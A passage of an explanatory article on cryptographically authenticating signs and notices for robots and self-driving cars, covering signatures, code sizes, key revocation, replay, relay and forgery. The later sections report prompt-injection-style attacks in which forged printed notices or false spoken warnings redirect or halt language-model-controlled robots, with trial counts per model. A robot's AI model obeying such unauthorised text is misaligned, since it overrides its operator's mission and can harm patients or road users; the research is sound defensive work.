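R = r·B

h = hash(R, A, M)

S = r + h·a

The last sum wraps around at a fixed large number, as hours do on a clock. A hash is a function that turns any data into a number of fixed length, and changing one letter of the data gives a completely different number. The signature consists of R and S, which are 32 bytes each.

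A robot that has the message, the signature and the public key recalculates h and checks that

S·B = R + h·A

The two sides match for a genuine signature because S·B equals r·B + h·a·B. If someone changes "no robots" to "robots allowed", h changes and the two sides no longer match. Only someone with the private key can calculate a new S that makes them match again.

### From the issuer to the robot's decision

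Suppose the university wants to close a door to delivery robots. A signed notice would work like this:

1. The university fixes the content, including the rule, the door's position and the dates.
2. Its software signs those exact bytes with the university's private key.
3. Staff print the content and signature as a QR code, or write them to a radio tag.
4. The robot reads the code and separates the content from the signature.
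5. It finds the issuer's public key in a certificate like the ones that accompany vehicles' radio messages.
6. It checks the signature.
7. It checks that the certificate covers this kind of rule at this place, that the dates are valid and that it is at the door described.
8. Ordinary program code applies the rule.

Without step 7, any approved issuer could close any door. For example, a car park company with a valid key for its own car parks could sign a notice at the library, and the signature would pass step 6.

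The robot also has to take the rule from the signed data rather than from the words printed around it. Otherwise an attacker could leave the genuine code in place and change the words. If the words and the signed data disagree, the robot has a good reason to ask its operator.

A valid signature doesn't make a sign's content true, as the traffic-light attack showed. It also doesn't prove that the sign is the original rather than a copy.

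### Most "smart" signs aren't signed

Several proposals add machine-readable codes to road signs, but some protect only against damage. *"Invisible" 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs* describes a code developed at 3M, made of film that looks transparent to people but dark to an infrared camera. The version that Snyder, Dunn and colleagues tested on the road holds six bytes of data and six of error correction. Six bytes are enough to distinguish 281 trillion signs but too few to hold a digital signature, so anyone with suitable film could make a valid code.

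*Reliable Smart Road Signs* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes software meant to detect tampering with such codes. The software corrects the errors in a code and counts them, then raises an alarm with a probability that depends on the count. The probabilities are chosen to limit the harm from an attacker who knows the method. In one calculation, with 4,096 possible signs and a 5% chance of misreading each symbol, the method reduced the worst-case harm from 5,774 to 100 on the paper's scale, with almost no false alarms.

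That cost includes a term that favours the defender when an attacker has to change more symbols. In practice, covering the whole code with a sticker may take no more effort than covering part of it. If the sticker contains another valid code, the software finds no more errors than it would on a genuine sign. Sayin and colleagues also point out that people can't see or interpret an infrared code, so a passer-by wouldn't notice the change.

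Another proposal is an invisible security patch that reflects ultraviolet light and holds an encrypted hash of the sign's information. If someone alters the sign, the patch no longer matches, and the car warns its driver to take over. But if every car needs the same secret key to check a patch, an attacker could extract it from one car and make patches for any sign. A digital signature avoids this because cars hold only the public key, which can't be used to forge patches.

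*Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (Peña Queralta, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to hide an indoor robot's map by hashing it. The operator gives the robot a list of hashes, each calculated from a landmark's type and position. When the robot detects a landmark, it hashes nearby positions until one matches the list. In an office measuring 30 by 25 metres, a robot used 17 of 23 QR codes as landmarks, and its position was never more than 41.3 cm off. Finding a match usually took less than a tenth of the time needed to read the code from the picture.

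A forger can't add a landmark to this map, because its hash wouldn't be on the list. But the hashes don't prove who made the list, so the operator would still have to sign it or deliver it securely. Someone who steals the list could also work out where the landmarks are by hashing every possible position. At the 2 cm spacing the researchers used, the office has about 1.9 million positions. Each hash takes under 500 nanoseconds, so a thief could try them all in about a second for each type and height of landmark. A deliberately slow hash that takes 0.3 seconds would increase this to six and a half days, but the robot's search of one square metre could then take more than 12 minutes.

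### Signed signs on paper, signed plates on the road

Two US patents propose signatures for traffic signs. In *Nonreputable authenticated traffic signs* (2021), the car's camera detects a sign, and a reader uses the authority's public key to check a certificate on the sign's radio tag. The car also compares the position stored on the tag with the sign's actual position. If either check fails, the car may ignore the sign and report it to the police. This would keep the car from obeying a home-made stop sign, but it would also drive past genuine stop signs if it ignored every sign with a broken tag.

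*System and cryptographic hardening method for traffic signal verification* (2024) instead gives the sign a transmitter that broadcasts a signed and encrypted identity number for the type of sign on display. The car checks this number against the sign its camera recognises. If a prankster changed only the display, the check would fail. Someone who broke into the sign's control system might still get a false sign accepted, because the same command sets both the display and the broadcast.

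ISO/IEC 20248 is a standard for signing the data in barcodes and radio tags. ISO (2022) describes it as an open method for checking the data's origin and integrity offline. The signed data stays small because the certificate, which the reader can store in advance, contains the public key and a description of how to interpret the data. The standard doesn't specify which cryptography to use or how to manage keys, so two systems that follow it may still be unable to check each other's signs.

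The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Protection | How a machine reads it | What has been done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | Error correction | Infrared camera and lamp | Road test with 15 signs in 2017 |
| Sayin and colleagues | Error correction and an alarm | Infrared camera | Calculations |
| Security patches | Encrypted hash | Camera and ultraviolet-reflecting patch | Research proposal |
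| Peña Queralta and colleagues | List of hashes | Laser scanner or ordinary camera | Simulations and an office test |
| *Nonreputable authenticated traffic signs* | Signature and position | Radio tag | Patent only |
| *System and cryptographic hardening method for traffic signal verification* | Signature | Radio broadcast and camera | Patent only |
| ISO/IEC 20248 | Signature | Barcode or radio tag | Published standard with products on sale |

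No road sign with a digital signature appears to be in regular public service in 2026. The nearest products identify vehicles. Tönnjes' *DigSig technology protects digital vehicle identities from tampering* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 20248 signatures for the company's radio number plates and windscreen stickers. Officials can check these signatures offline.

Radio plates are already in use. According to WIoT Group's *RFID Chips in Vehicle License Plates*, 70,000 vehicles in the Cayman Islands have plates and stickers from Tönnjes, and the company was due to supply the Philippines with more than 25 million stickers by the end of 2024. It is less clear how many of these carry signatures. RFID Journal's *Honduras, Philippines Deploying RFID-enabled License Plate System* describes an earlier design that, instead of signatures, uses the secret-key exchange found in more secure radio tags. That suits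 a government that controls all the readers, but giving every company that runs a robot the secret keys needed to check plates would be risky.

### How big a signed code has to be

The university's notice could fit into 42 bytes:

| Content | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Format, issuer and key number | 7 |
| Sign number | 4 |
| Position, floor, direction and area covered | 13 |
| Rule and type of machine | 4 |
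| Start and end dates | 8 |
| Daily hours | 4 |
| Spare | 2 |

An Ed25519 signature adds 64 bytes, for a total of 106. At medium error correction, a QR code with 41 squares on each side holds exactly 106 bytes. The next size up, 45 × 45, holds 122 and leaves some room for changes. Without the signature, a 29 × 29 code would be enough.

As a rule of thumb, a smartphone can read a QR code from about ten times the code's width, according to QRStuff's *What Size Should A Printed QR Code Be?* By that rule, a robot 5 metres from a door would need a code half a metre wide, which is large but possible. A car 60 metres away would need one 6 metres wide, wider than a traffic lane.

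A better camera changes this a great deal. In the 3M test, on a motorway near Detroit, the improved system read codes only 0.56 metres wide from an average of 95 metres by day and 86 metres at night. The number of camera pixels that cover each square explains much of the difference:

pixels per square = (width of square × pixels across picture) ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the angle of view))

The 3M code had only 11 squares on each side, so each square was about 5 cm wide. The camera spread 2,448 pixels over a narrow view of 29.6 degrees, which gives 2.5 pixels per square at 95 metres. Snyder and colleagues give two pixels per square as the theoretical minimum.

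If a signed 45 × 45 code needs the same 2.5 pixels per square, this camera could read one 0.56 metres wide from about 23 metres. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in 1.7 seconds. A code readable from 60 metres would have to be about 1.45 metres wide, which might fit on a motorway sign but not on an ordinary stop sign. A 12 cm code would be enough for the robot at 5 metres.

These figures assume a clear view and a camera as good as 3M's. They also leave little margin for fast roads, where Snyder and colleagues want a range of 150 metres. A signed code of this kind would have to be about 3.6 metres wide to achieve that range.

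### Short numbers and radio

A sign could instead carry only its number, like the safer door codes described earlier, and the robot could look that number up in a signed list. A six-byte number fits into a 21 × 21 QR code, and the 3M camera could read one 0.56 metres wide from about 50 metres. At 42 bytes per sign, the list for a campus with 2,000 signs would take up 84 kilobytes, and one signature could cover all of it. The robot could download the list before setting off, so it wouldn't need a connection at the door.

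The list also records where each rule applies and where signs should be, so removing a sign no longer cancels its rule. But yesterday's list won't include a sign that a repair crew put up this morning, and a robot that rejected the sign for that reason would ignore a genuine warning. A full signature on the sign would let the robot check it at once.

Radio avoids the problem of reading small squares. The traditional Bluetooth beacon message holds only 31 bytes, but newer versions of Bluetooth can broadcast the 106-byte notice in one packet, and the notice's size then has little effect on range. But a radio signal doesn't stop at a doorway, as the late and early blocking in the bathroom test showed, so the signed content has to include the door's name, and the robot has to know which door it is facing.

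Roesner and colleagues suggest using Bluetooth to deliver the detailed rule while the device is still some distance away, and then a simple visual mark to show exactly what the rule applies to. This would also hide the delay from downloading a passport.

Passive radio tags, which have no battery, suit robots better than cars. Tag readers typically detect them from no more than about 10 metres, and a car at 30 mph needs about twice that distance to stop.

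### Where the robot gets its keys

A robot needs at least one public key that it already trusts, called a root key, which its maker or operator usually installs. It can't trust an issuer's key just because it is printed on the sign, since a forger could print their own key next to their own signature. The root key's owner might sign a certificate for a city, and the city might then sign one for the university. The robot checks each certificate in turn, and no certificate should grant more authority than the one above it.

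The sign could carry the last certificate so that a visiting robot doesn't have to download it. A very compact certificate might need 136 bytes: 32 for the university's public key, 64 for the city's signature and 40 for the area, powers and dates. That brings the total to 242 bytes and increases the QR code to 61 × 61 modules. Common certificate formats are considerably larger, so storing certificates on the robot is usually better.

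Someone also has to choose the root authorities. On a campus, the university can give its key to every robot company it lets in. The choice is much harder on open streets, which have no fixed set of issuers.

### Stolen keys and robots without a connection

A thief with the university's private key could sign any rule that the key's certificate allows, and the rule would pass every check. The key is much harder to copy if it is kept in a secure chip that signs data but never releases the key. A narrow certificate limits the damage, since a key certified for one building can't sign valid rules for the rest of the campus.

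After a key is stolen, the authority has to tell robots to stop trusting it, which also invalidates every genuine sign made with it. If one key signed all 2,000 signs, staff would have to replace them all, but with a separate key for every 100 signs, they would replace only 100. Robots can't just accept signs dated before the theft, because the thief can put any date on a forged sign. With a signed list, the university can re-sign the list with a new key and leave the signs in place.

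A robot without a connection won't know about the theft. The usual remedy is a signed list of cancelled keys, which the robot downloads whenever it can. The longest time that a stolen key remains useful is then

time to discover and report the theft + greatest age of list that robots accept

If the university takes three days to report a stolen key and robots accept lists up to a day old, the thief can use the key for up to four days. Short-lived certificates work similarly. The university could renew its certificate every day without changing the key, so the printed signs would stay valid. Robots would stop trusting a stolen key once its last certificate expired.

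Under a stricter limit, such as rejecting all signs after one day without a network connection, a robot would ignore genuine warnings on the second day of a two-day outage. The operator could let it keep obeying prohibitions while it refuses new permissions, but the thief could then still stop it with false prohibitions.

The contents list of ISO/IEC 20248 (ISO, 2022) includes a mandatory annex on revoking, or cancelling, signatures or certificates. Tönnjes also says that offline checking requires the necessary keys and certificate information. Neither removes the delay before an offline robot learns of a theft. For copied tags, ISO (2018) suggested including the tag's own secure identifier in the signed data.

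### Larger signatures for the quantum era

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an Ed25519 private key from the public one, and signatures made with that key would then no longer prove who issued a sign. Road signs can stay up for more than ten years, so an authority that starts signing them now has to plan for this. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published two signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. It has also selected a third scheme, Falcon, to standardize.

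Their signatures are much larger. In the table, each signature is added to the same 42 bytes of content. The last two columns are based on squares the same size as those in the half-metre code for the robot, and on the 3M camera at 2.5 pixels per square.

| Data on the sign | Total bytes | Squares per side | Width with the same squares | Range of a 0.56-metre code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and Ed25519 signature | 106 | 45 | 0.50 m | 23 m |
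| Content and Falcon-512 signature | 708 | 101 | 1.12 m | 10 m |
| Content and ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,462 | 165, at the lowest error correction | 1.83 m | 6 m |
| Content and smallest SLH-DSA signature | 7,898 | Too large for any QR code | – | – |

Even ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, produces a signature too large for any QR code at medium error correction. A code at the lowest correction level would tolerate less dirt and scratching, which matters on an outdoor sign. The ML-DSA notice is also too long for a single Bluetooth broadcast, which carries at most 1,650 bytes even when split over several packets.

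The signed list is best suited to this change. One ML-DSA-44 signature of 2,420 bytes would add about 3% to the 84-kilobyte campus list, and the codes on the doors would stay at 21 × 21 squares. The robots would need new root keys and software that can check the new signatures, but nobody would have to reprint a sign.

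## What stops a genuine sign from being copied or moved?

A signature alone can't stop a genuine sign from being copied or moved. A photograph of a signed code contains the same data as the original, so it passes the same check. A robot can detect many copied or moved signs by checking signed details, such as position and dates, against where and when it reads the sign, but only if it can trust its own position estimate and clock. It can notice that a sign is missing only if it knows the sign should be there.

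A replay reuses a genuine signed message in another place or at another time. The copy can be a projected image. *MobilBye* (2019) describes a drone that projected a speed limit sign for a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera. The system reported a limit of 90 km/h on a 30 km/h city road. In separate tests, a projection lasting a tenth of a second was enough. A car that required signatures would have rejected this invented sign, but the same projector could show a picture of a genuine signed one.

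Four things can go wrong with a sign whose signature is valid. The table shows which checks could reveal each problem.

| Problem | Signed position | Signed dates | Live answer from the sign | Unclonable marker | List of expected signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in another place | If far enough away | No | Yes, unless someone relays the answer | From close up | With a reliable position |
| Original in another place | If far enough away | No | No | No | With a reliable position |
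| Expired sign still up | No | Yes | If the owner has updated the sign | No | If the list is current |
| Sign missing or covered | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Signing the position

*MobilBye* proposes putting a code on each road sign that contains the sign's type, its coordinates and a signature. Baker (2015) had discussed the same idea on a cryptography mailing list, in *How to crypto secure speed limit signs*, as a way to keep fake signs from fooling certain Ford cars.

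Baker's main concern was installation. A road authority can keep a stock of identical 55 mph signs, but a sign whose coordinates are digitally signed works in only one place. The coordinates would have to be accurate to about 10 metres, and the authority might not know them that precisely until the crew arrived. The crew might then have to generate the signature and print the code on site. Alternatively, they could send the measured position to the office and receive the signature back, so they wouldn't have to carry the private key. Another participant, Stephan Neuhaus, expected the main cost to be training installers to put the right signs in the right places. If they swapped two signs, cars would treat both as replays.

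*MobilBye* acknowledges that false satellite signals can defeat the position check by making a copied sign appear to be in the right place. Such signals can also make a car reject every genuine sign, because none of the signed positions match the car's false position. Baker worried more about replacing posted signs with a database of coordinates, because false satellite signals could then disrupt a whole country's roads. If posted signs carry digital signatures, an attacker who wants to raise the speed limit needs a suitable copied sign as well as a transmitter.

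### How far away does a copy have to be?

Suppose a code at the library says that robots may enter, and an attacker puts a copy on a laboratory door 40 metres away. At the laboratory, the robot compares the position in the code with its own estimate and accepts the code if the difference is below a limit, T. If the robot's errors along the line between the doors follow a bell curve,

chance of accepting the copy = Φ((T − D) ÷ σ) − Φ((−T − D) ÷ σ)

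where D is the 40 metres between the doors, σ is the robot's typical position error, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A limit of twice the typical error accepts about 95% of genuine codes.

| Typical error | Limit | Genuine codes accepted | Copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m, outdoors | 10 m | 95% | About one in a billion |
| 50 m, indoors | 100 m | 95% | 88% |
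| 50 m, indoors | 10 m | 16% | 12% |

The check works very well outdoors but is almost useless indoors. A stricter limit indoors stops most copies but also makes the robot reject 84% of genuine codes.

Even outdoors, the check works only if the copy is far enough from the original sign. If the laboratory were 10 metres from the library, the robot would accept the copy half the time. The one-in-a-billion figure is also too optimistic, because satellite signals that bounce off tall buildings cause large errors more often than a bell curve predicts.

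Indoor robots can locate themselves much more precisely with lasers or cameras. The office robot tested by Peña Queralta and colleagues measured its position precisely enough to reveal a copy 40 metres from the original, provided nobody had moved the landmarks. A copy on the floor above could have the same coordinates as the original, so the robot must also detect which floor it is on.

### Signs that face the wrong way

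Someone can also turn a genuine sign at a junction so that it faces the wrong road. Its position hardly changes, so checking its coordinates won't reveal the problem.

*System and Method for Detecting Traffic Pole Attacks for Vehicles* (2023), a patent application, proposes giving each pole a transmitter that broadcasts an encrypted and signed identity number. The car uses its navigation system to identify the pole that applies to its lane, then tries to decrypt the number with that pole's key. If decryption fails, the car ignores the sign on that pole and can flag the pole as turned. If the navigation system gets the lane wrong, the car could reject the correct sign.

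A printed code can include the direction the sign should face. A robot can compare this with the sign's actual direction, which it estimates from the code's shape in the picture and the robot's own heading. This check needs less precision than the position check, because a sign turned towards a crossing road is usually off by about 90 degrees.

### Dates and electronic signs

A signed end date lets a robot reject a roadworks notice that the crew forgot to take down. It also limits how long an attacker can use a photograph of an old permission.

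If printed signs carry expiry dates, staff have to keep replacing them. On a campus with 2,000 signs, codes that last 30 days would require about 67 replacements a day. Codes that last a year would require only five or six a day, but a permission the university had withdrawn could stay valid for months. If staff fell behind, robots would start to ignore genuine warnings with expired codes.

An electronic sign can display a new code every minute with the current time, so a photograph of it soon becomes useless. An attacker could still film the sign and show the live video on a screen at another door. The robot also needs an accurate clock. If it gets both its time and its position from a satellite receiver, false satellite signals can change both.

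### Signs that answer a question

A robot can send a powered sign a new random number, as readers do with secure radio tags, and the sign can reply with a signature covering both the number and the sign's rule. An attacker can't reuse a recorded reply because each robot sends a different number. However, a sign that has been moved still replies correctly, so this check doesn't detect the move. If the battery runs out, the sign stops replying, and the robot can't tell whether the sign is dead or missing.

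An attacker can also relay the exchange in real time, with one radio at the laboratory and another at the library. The radios pass the robot's number to the real sign and the answer back to the robot, so the signature is genuine. A technique called distance bounding can reveal this by measuring how long the answer takes:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × (total time − sign's processing time) ÷ 2

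A radio signal takes about 13 nanoseconds to travel to a sign 2 metres away and back. Relaying it to a sign 40 metres further away adds at least 267 nanoseconds.

Calculating a signature takes far longer than this, and an error of one microsecond in the processing time would change the measured distance by 150 metres. The robot therefore times a much simpler step. It sends one random bit, and the sign immediately returns a bit that depends on both the robot's bit and a secret bit chosen in advance. After, say, 20 rounds, the sign adds a digital signature to the whole exchange. A relay that is too far away has to guess a bit in each round to reply in time, so its chance of success is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Both the robot and the sign need special radios, so an ordinary Bluetooth beacon wouldn't work.

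### Markers that are hard to copy

Some markers have fine details that even their maker can't reproduce. Geng, Noh and colleagues (2016), in *High-fidelity spherical cholesteric liquid crystal Bragg reflectors generating unclonable patterns*, proposed making them from cholesteric liquid crystals. The rod-shaped molecules in these materials line up in a direction that gradually twists, like the steps of a spiral staircase. The twist reflects a narrow band of wavelengths around

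wavelength = refractive index × length of one full twist × cos(angle between the light and the axis of the twist)

Agha, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Unclonable human-invisible machine vision markers leveraging the omnidirectional chiral Bragg diffraction*, give the example of a twist 225 nanometres long in a material with a refractive index of 1.6. Light arriving along the twist's axis reflects at a wavelength of 360 nanometres, which is ultraviolet and invisible to people.

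To make a marker, researchers form the liquid crystal into tiny spheres, harden them and fix them in transparent glue. Each sphere reflects some light straight back and some sideways to its neighbours, which redirect that light towards the camera at shorter wavelengths. The pattern of spots depends on the size and position of every sphere and changes with the lighting. The spheres settle at random, so two markers that show the same QR code still look different under a microscope. A forger would have to reproduce the arrangement of hundreds of spheres, and an ordinary photograph of the marker wouldn't change with the lighting as the marker does.

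Someone first has to enrol each marker. *Innovative Applications Enabled by the Versatile Structural Color of Cholesteric Liquid Crystals* (Lagerwall, 2026) describes recording the pattern with a microscope connected to a laptop and storing it in a database. A later reading counts as genuine if it is similar enough to the stored one. With a threshold of 74% similarity, the system rejects about 10% of genuine markers. Lagerwall co-founded Trace Crystal, a company that sells this method for authenticating jewellery and artworks.

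The main weakness for robots is that the unique details are visible only from close up. *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (Schwartz, Geng and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that an attacker with the right equipment could make markers with false patterns and cover the genuine ones. A robot that read only the large pattern from a distance might accept the false markers. The researchers suggest that a dedicated robot could regularly inspect the markers from close up. Unlike a passing car, a delivery robot could also stop at a door and hold a suitable camera against the marker.

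Schwartz and colleagues also argue that nobody could transfer the coating to another object without visible damage. That would help if the marker were on the door itself, but a thief could still take a removable panel with its marker intact.

Outdoor evidence is limited. Schwartz and colleagues took two photographs of one coating outdoors from several metres away and used its unusual polarisation to remove most of the background, but a branch that moved between the photographs stayed visible. Agha and colleagues photographed samples outdoors on a cloudy day to measure their colours. They also used a torch next to the camera to detect a 10 cm marker in real time on a window with trees and a lawn behind it. None of these tests checked a marker's microscopic pattern outdoors.

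In *Encoding Information as Unobtrusive Graphical Patterns Using Cholesteric Spherical Reflectors*, Avşar (2025) later tried to detect 5 cm markers with cameras and a torch meant for a robot arm, but failed under realistic conditions. In an indoor test, a phone camera detected a marker from up to about 4 metres away. The glue also became brittle over time. Schwartz and colleagues had expected the markers to last outdoors because similar materials last in displays and projectors, but they hadn't tested this.

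### Linking a key to the place where a camera saw it

A visible code can also help a vehicle work out where a radio message came from. Shoghi Ghalehshahii, Hadidi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Location-Aware Authentication and Communication for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, designed such a system for cars:

1. Each car displays its public key in a QR code.
2. Nearby cars read the code with the cameras they already use to map their surroundings, and store the key with the car's position for one minute.
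3. A car that wants to send a warning signs it, together with the current time, and broadcasts it with the public key.
4. The receiver checks the signature, rejects messages more than 5 seconds old, and looks for the key among those it has recently seen.
5. If it finds the key, it knows which car sent the warning and where that car is.

If the receiver can't see the sender, it can rely on other cars that have verified the message. Each direct confirmation counts as one half, and each confirmation of a confirmation as one third. The receiver accepts the message when the total reaches 1, so two dishonest cars could get a false message accepted by each confirming it directly.

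The researchers tested the protocol on an emulated network of 21 cars, without real cameras. Checking a message from a visible car took about 30 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 40 cm. Each further step through other cars added about 650 milliseconds, most of it waiting for confirmations, in which the same car would travel almost 9 metres. The confirmation system was practically useless on a single-lane street, where each car could see only the cars directly in front of and behind it.

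A door could use the same method by displaying a key and broadcasting signed rules, which would let a robot link a radio message to a particular door. But Shoghi Ghalehshahii and colleagues acknowledge that they can't stop someone from copying a displayed key. An attacker could put a copy of the library's key on the laboratory door, and a robot there might apply the library's permission to the laboratory.

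The 5-second limit wouldn't prevent this if the robot were within range of the library's transmitter or the attacker relayed the message quickly. The researchers consider a quick rebroadcast harmless because it only helps spread a car's warning, but a rebroadcast could do harm if the message were a permission for one particular door.

### Noticing that a sign is missing

Checks on a sign's data can't reveal that a sign is missing, because there is no data to check. *bAdvertisement* (2022) suggests that cars could ignore any traffic sign that lacks a verification code. But an attacker could then make cars ignore a stop sign by covering its code.

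A robot with a list like the university's could notice a missing sign. For roads, both *bAdvertisement* and *MobilBye* suggest a shared database of signs that other drivers keep up to date. *MobilBye* notes that this needs an internet connection and is vulnerable to cyberattacks and false satellite positions.

A single failure to detect a sign is weak evidence that it is gone. According to *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), looking for map changes using a single drive produces false detections because one vehicle has a limited view. Suppose each robot misses 10% of the signs it passes. If their errors are independent, the chance that three robots in a row miss a sign that is still there is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. On a campus with 2,000 signs, checking each sign this way once a day would still cause about two false alarms a day.

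The robots' errors may not be independent, since a parked lorry can hide a sign from every robot for an hour. Spreading the checks over a day would help, but it would also delay the report of a sign that someone had really removed. *RTMap* (2025), a system that combines observations from many drives to update maps, leaves distinguishing temporary obstructions from permanent changes for future work.

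It is also unclear how many vehicles are needed for reliable updates. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) describes this question as insufficiently explored and studies it with simulated fleets that miss signs, misread them and report signs that aren't there.

A robot can check a sign against its neighbours without a connection. Schwartz and colleagues suggest comparing each marker with others that should be nearby. For example, the signed data at one door could include the number of the next door's sign and the distance to it. If the robot didn't find that sign, it would detect that something was wrong. This check could also reveal a single sign copied into the wrong corridor, but not a whole row copied with the same spacing.

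Roadworks disrupt both kinds of check. Crews cover some signs, move others and put up new ones, so a genuine change can look like tampering. A robot that trusted only its map would not trust new notices, just like one with an outdated list, and might keep following a sign that the crew had covered.

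## How much should a sign be allowed to authorise?

A sign without a digital signature should usually be able to make a robot more careful, but not permit it to do anything new. This rule suits a hospital or a campus, where one organisation controls the permissions. It works less well on streets, because a road worker with no digital key may need to direct a car onto the wrong side of the road. It also needs exceptions wherever stopping is dangerous.

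### The case for authenticated instructions only

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The notice might be genuine, forged or out of date. A physical safety check would approve the new plan because the robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anything, even though nobody with authority has changed the destination.

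The proposed solution is a signed mission. Before the robot sets off, an operator signs the mission's terms, including the package, the destination, the areas the robot may enter and the time limit. A language model can then propose any plan, but ordinary program code checks each action against the signed terms and rejects anything outside them. Text from the camera can describe the surroundings but can't change the mission. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission.

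With this design, security no longer depends on how well a model resists persuasion, which varies a great deal. The researchers gave two models false instructions as camera text, speech transcripts and printed notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The program code rejected all 109 actions.

That perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers counted an action as unauthorised if it broke the signed mission, which is also what the code checks. There is little evidence that the code lets ordinary work through. The code accepted all seven legitimate actions in a separate test, but with so few actions, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as about 35%. The researchers did not use a robot or a simulator.

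### The case for letting the agent judge

Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication works only where there is a fixed set of trusted people, such as the members of a household who share a smart speaker. Streets and disaster zones have no such set. Neither a resident who writes "bridge out" on cardboard nor a flagger who directs traffic around roadworks with a hand-held sign has a key, yet a car that ignored them could kill someone.

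Burbano and colleagues also object to switching off a robot's ability to read text. Designers add vision-language models so that robots can cope with situations nobody planned for, and in those situations a stranger's warning may be the only information available. The researchers therefore want the agent to decide whether an instruction is appropriate, given its physical state, surroundings and mission.

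They didn't build or test an agent that does this. Other researchers' model-based judging has worked best when the scene contradicts a forged sign. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, found a similar pattern with false spoken warnings. A claim that a motor was dangerously overheating, which a camera can't check, stopped a simulated home robot in 10.9% of trials, compared with 2.4% for a claim that liquid had spilled on the floor.

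Chepuri and Srivastava let unsigned text inform the robot's planning, and Burbano and colleagues accept that authentication can work in closed settings, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They still disagree about what a robot should do when someone without a key has something important to tell it.

One possible compromise comes from a method for software agents. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), isolating an agent from all untrusted content would rule out most realistic tasks. In its design, a separate model can extract a value from untrusted content, but only of a requested type, such as a date or an email address. Another component, which never sees the value, works out from trusted sources what the value should look like. The agent can act on the value only if it matches that expectation.

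A hospital robot could read door numbers this way, using its map to predict which numbers belong in each corridor. An order written on a door could not affect the robot, but a forger could still mislead it by swapping the numbers of two neighbouring rooms if the prediction allowed either number at both doors.

### Signs that can restrict but not permit

Liu and colleagues argue that a robot has to know what a sign's content is allowed to modify, as well as what it means. A simple answer is to let unsigned signs narrow what a robot does but never widen it. In symbols,

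allowed actions = P ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ …

P is the set of actions the operator permits, and each S is the set of actions that one unsigned sign does not forbid. The symbol ∩ means the robot may take only actions that are in every set.

No sign can add anything to P, so a forged "robots may enter" notice does not let a robot through a door that the operator has closed. Under the same rule, the robot stays out when a genuine "no entry" notice hangs next to a forged "entry permitted" one.

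Chepuri and Srivastava prove the part of this rule that concerns permissions. In their system, no text can make the code accept an action outside the signed mission. The proof assumes that the operator's key is secret, that the code works correctly and that the robot's estimate of its location is right. If the robot is in Room 103 but its software places it in Room 101, the code can approve a delivery to the wrong room.

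The formula also shows the rule's main weakness. Each forged prohibition removes some of a robot's permitted actions, so an attacker could halt a fleet by posting enough paper signs to leave the robots with none.

Steinberg and Gal measured how easily false warnings stop a robot, testing four models with the five most effective phrases. When they instructed the models to trust the audio, the robot stopped in 67.6% of trials on average. When they instructed the models to treat all audio as unreliable, the rate fell to 11.7%, but all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

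Waiting for a second warning might not help, because one attacker can supply both. With InternVL3.5, three different phrases stopped the robot 79% of the time, compared with 29% for the same phrase repeated three times. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 98% and 80%. The researchers suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated an automated train that used an AI model to detect signals in real pictures of a railway yard. A separate program checked each detection and rejected any that didn't look right. In one version, the researchers exempted stop signals from this check so that it could never wrongly reject one. The train therefore accepted every stop signal the AI detected, and so many were false that it halted at the start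 of all 500 runs and never reached a real signal.

A map of known signal positions got the train moving. It then ignored signals in unexpected places and stopped if it failed to detect one that the map showed. It travelled about 40 times as far as before, but about 20% of the runs still ended in a dangerous situation. A hospital robot that followed the same rule would ignore a "no entry" notice that a nurse had just put up.

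It may be better for the robot to obey the unsigned notice briefly while it asks its operator. The robot waits or takes another route, sends the operator a picture, and shares the answer with the rest of the fleet. If an operator needs two minutes for each notice, ten forged notices take up 20 minutes of staff time. If 30 robots passed each notice and each asked separately, the same ten notices would take up ten hours.

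### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose a self-driving car is halfway over a railway crossing when it detects a stop sign just beyond the tracks. The rule as stated would allow the car to stop at once, because stopping restricts its movement, but a train could then hit it. The car should clear the tracks first, whether or not the sign is genuine.

A drone low on power has a similar problem. If it has four minutes of flight left when a notice closes its landing pad, it can't reach another pad six minutes away, and hovering while it waits for an operator drains the battery. Landing next to the closed pad might be the least harmful choice.

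An unsigned sign may therefore remove options only while at least one safe option remains, and the robot must be able to work out which options are safe without relying on the sign. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

Attackers can also try to trigger those emergency actions. In an early test by the same researchers, the robot received a false instruction to return to base. The program code accepted it because the signed mission allowed that action, although the operator had meant it only for a low battery. Once the researchers added that condition, the code rejected the action. A signed mission blocks any action it doesn't permit, but attackers can still misuse a permitted action if the mission's author left out a condition.

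Some genuine directions also have to let a car do things it normally may not. For example, a flagger may direct traffic into the oncoming lane to get past roadworks. Under the rule, a car would obey the flagger's order to stop but not the order to use the oncoming lane, and would block the road. A remote operator could give permission after looking through the car's cameras, or the road authority could send signed details of the roadworks in advance. Both take preparation, and there may be no time for that in a disaster.

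### Keeping the last word away from the sign reader

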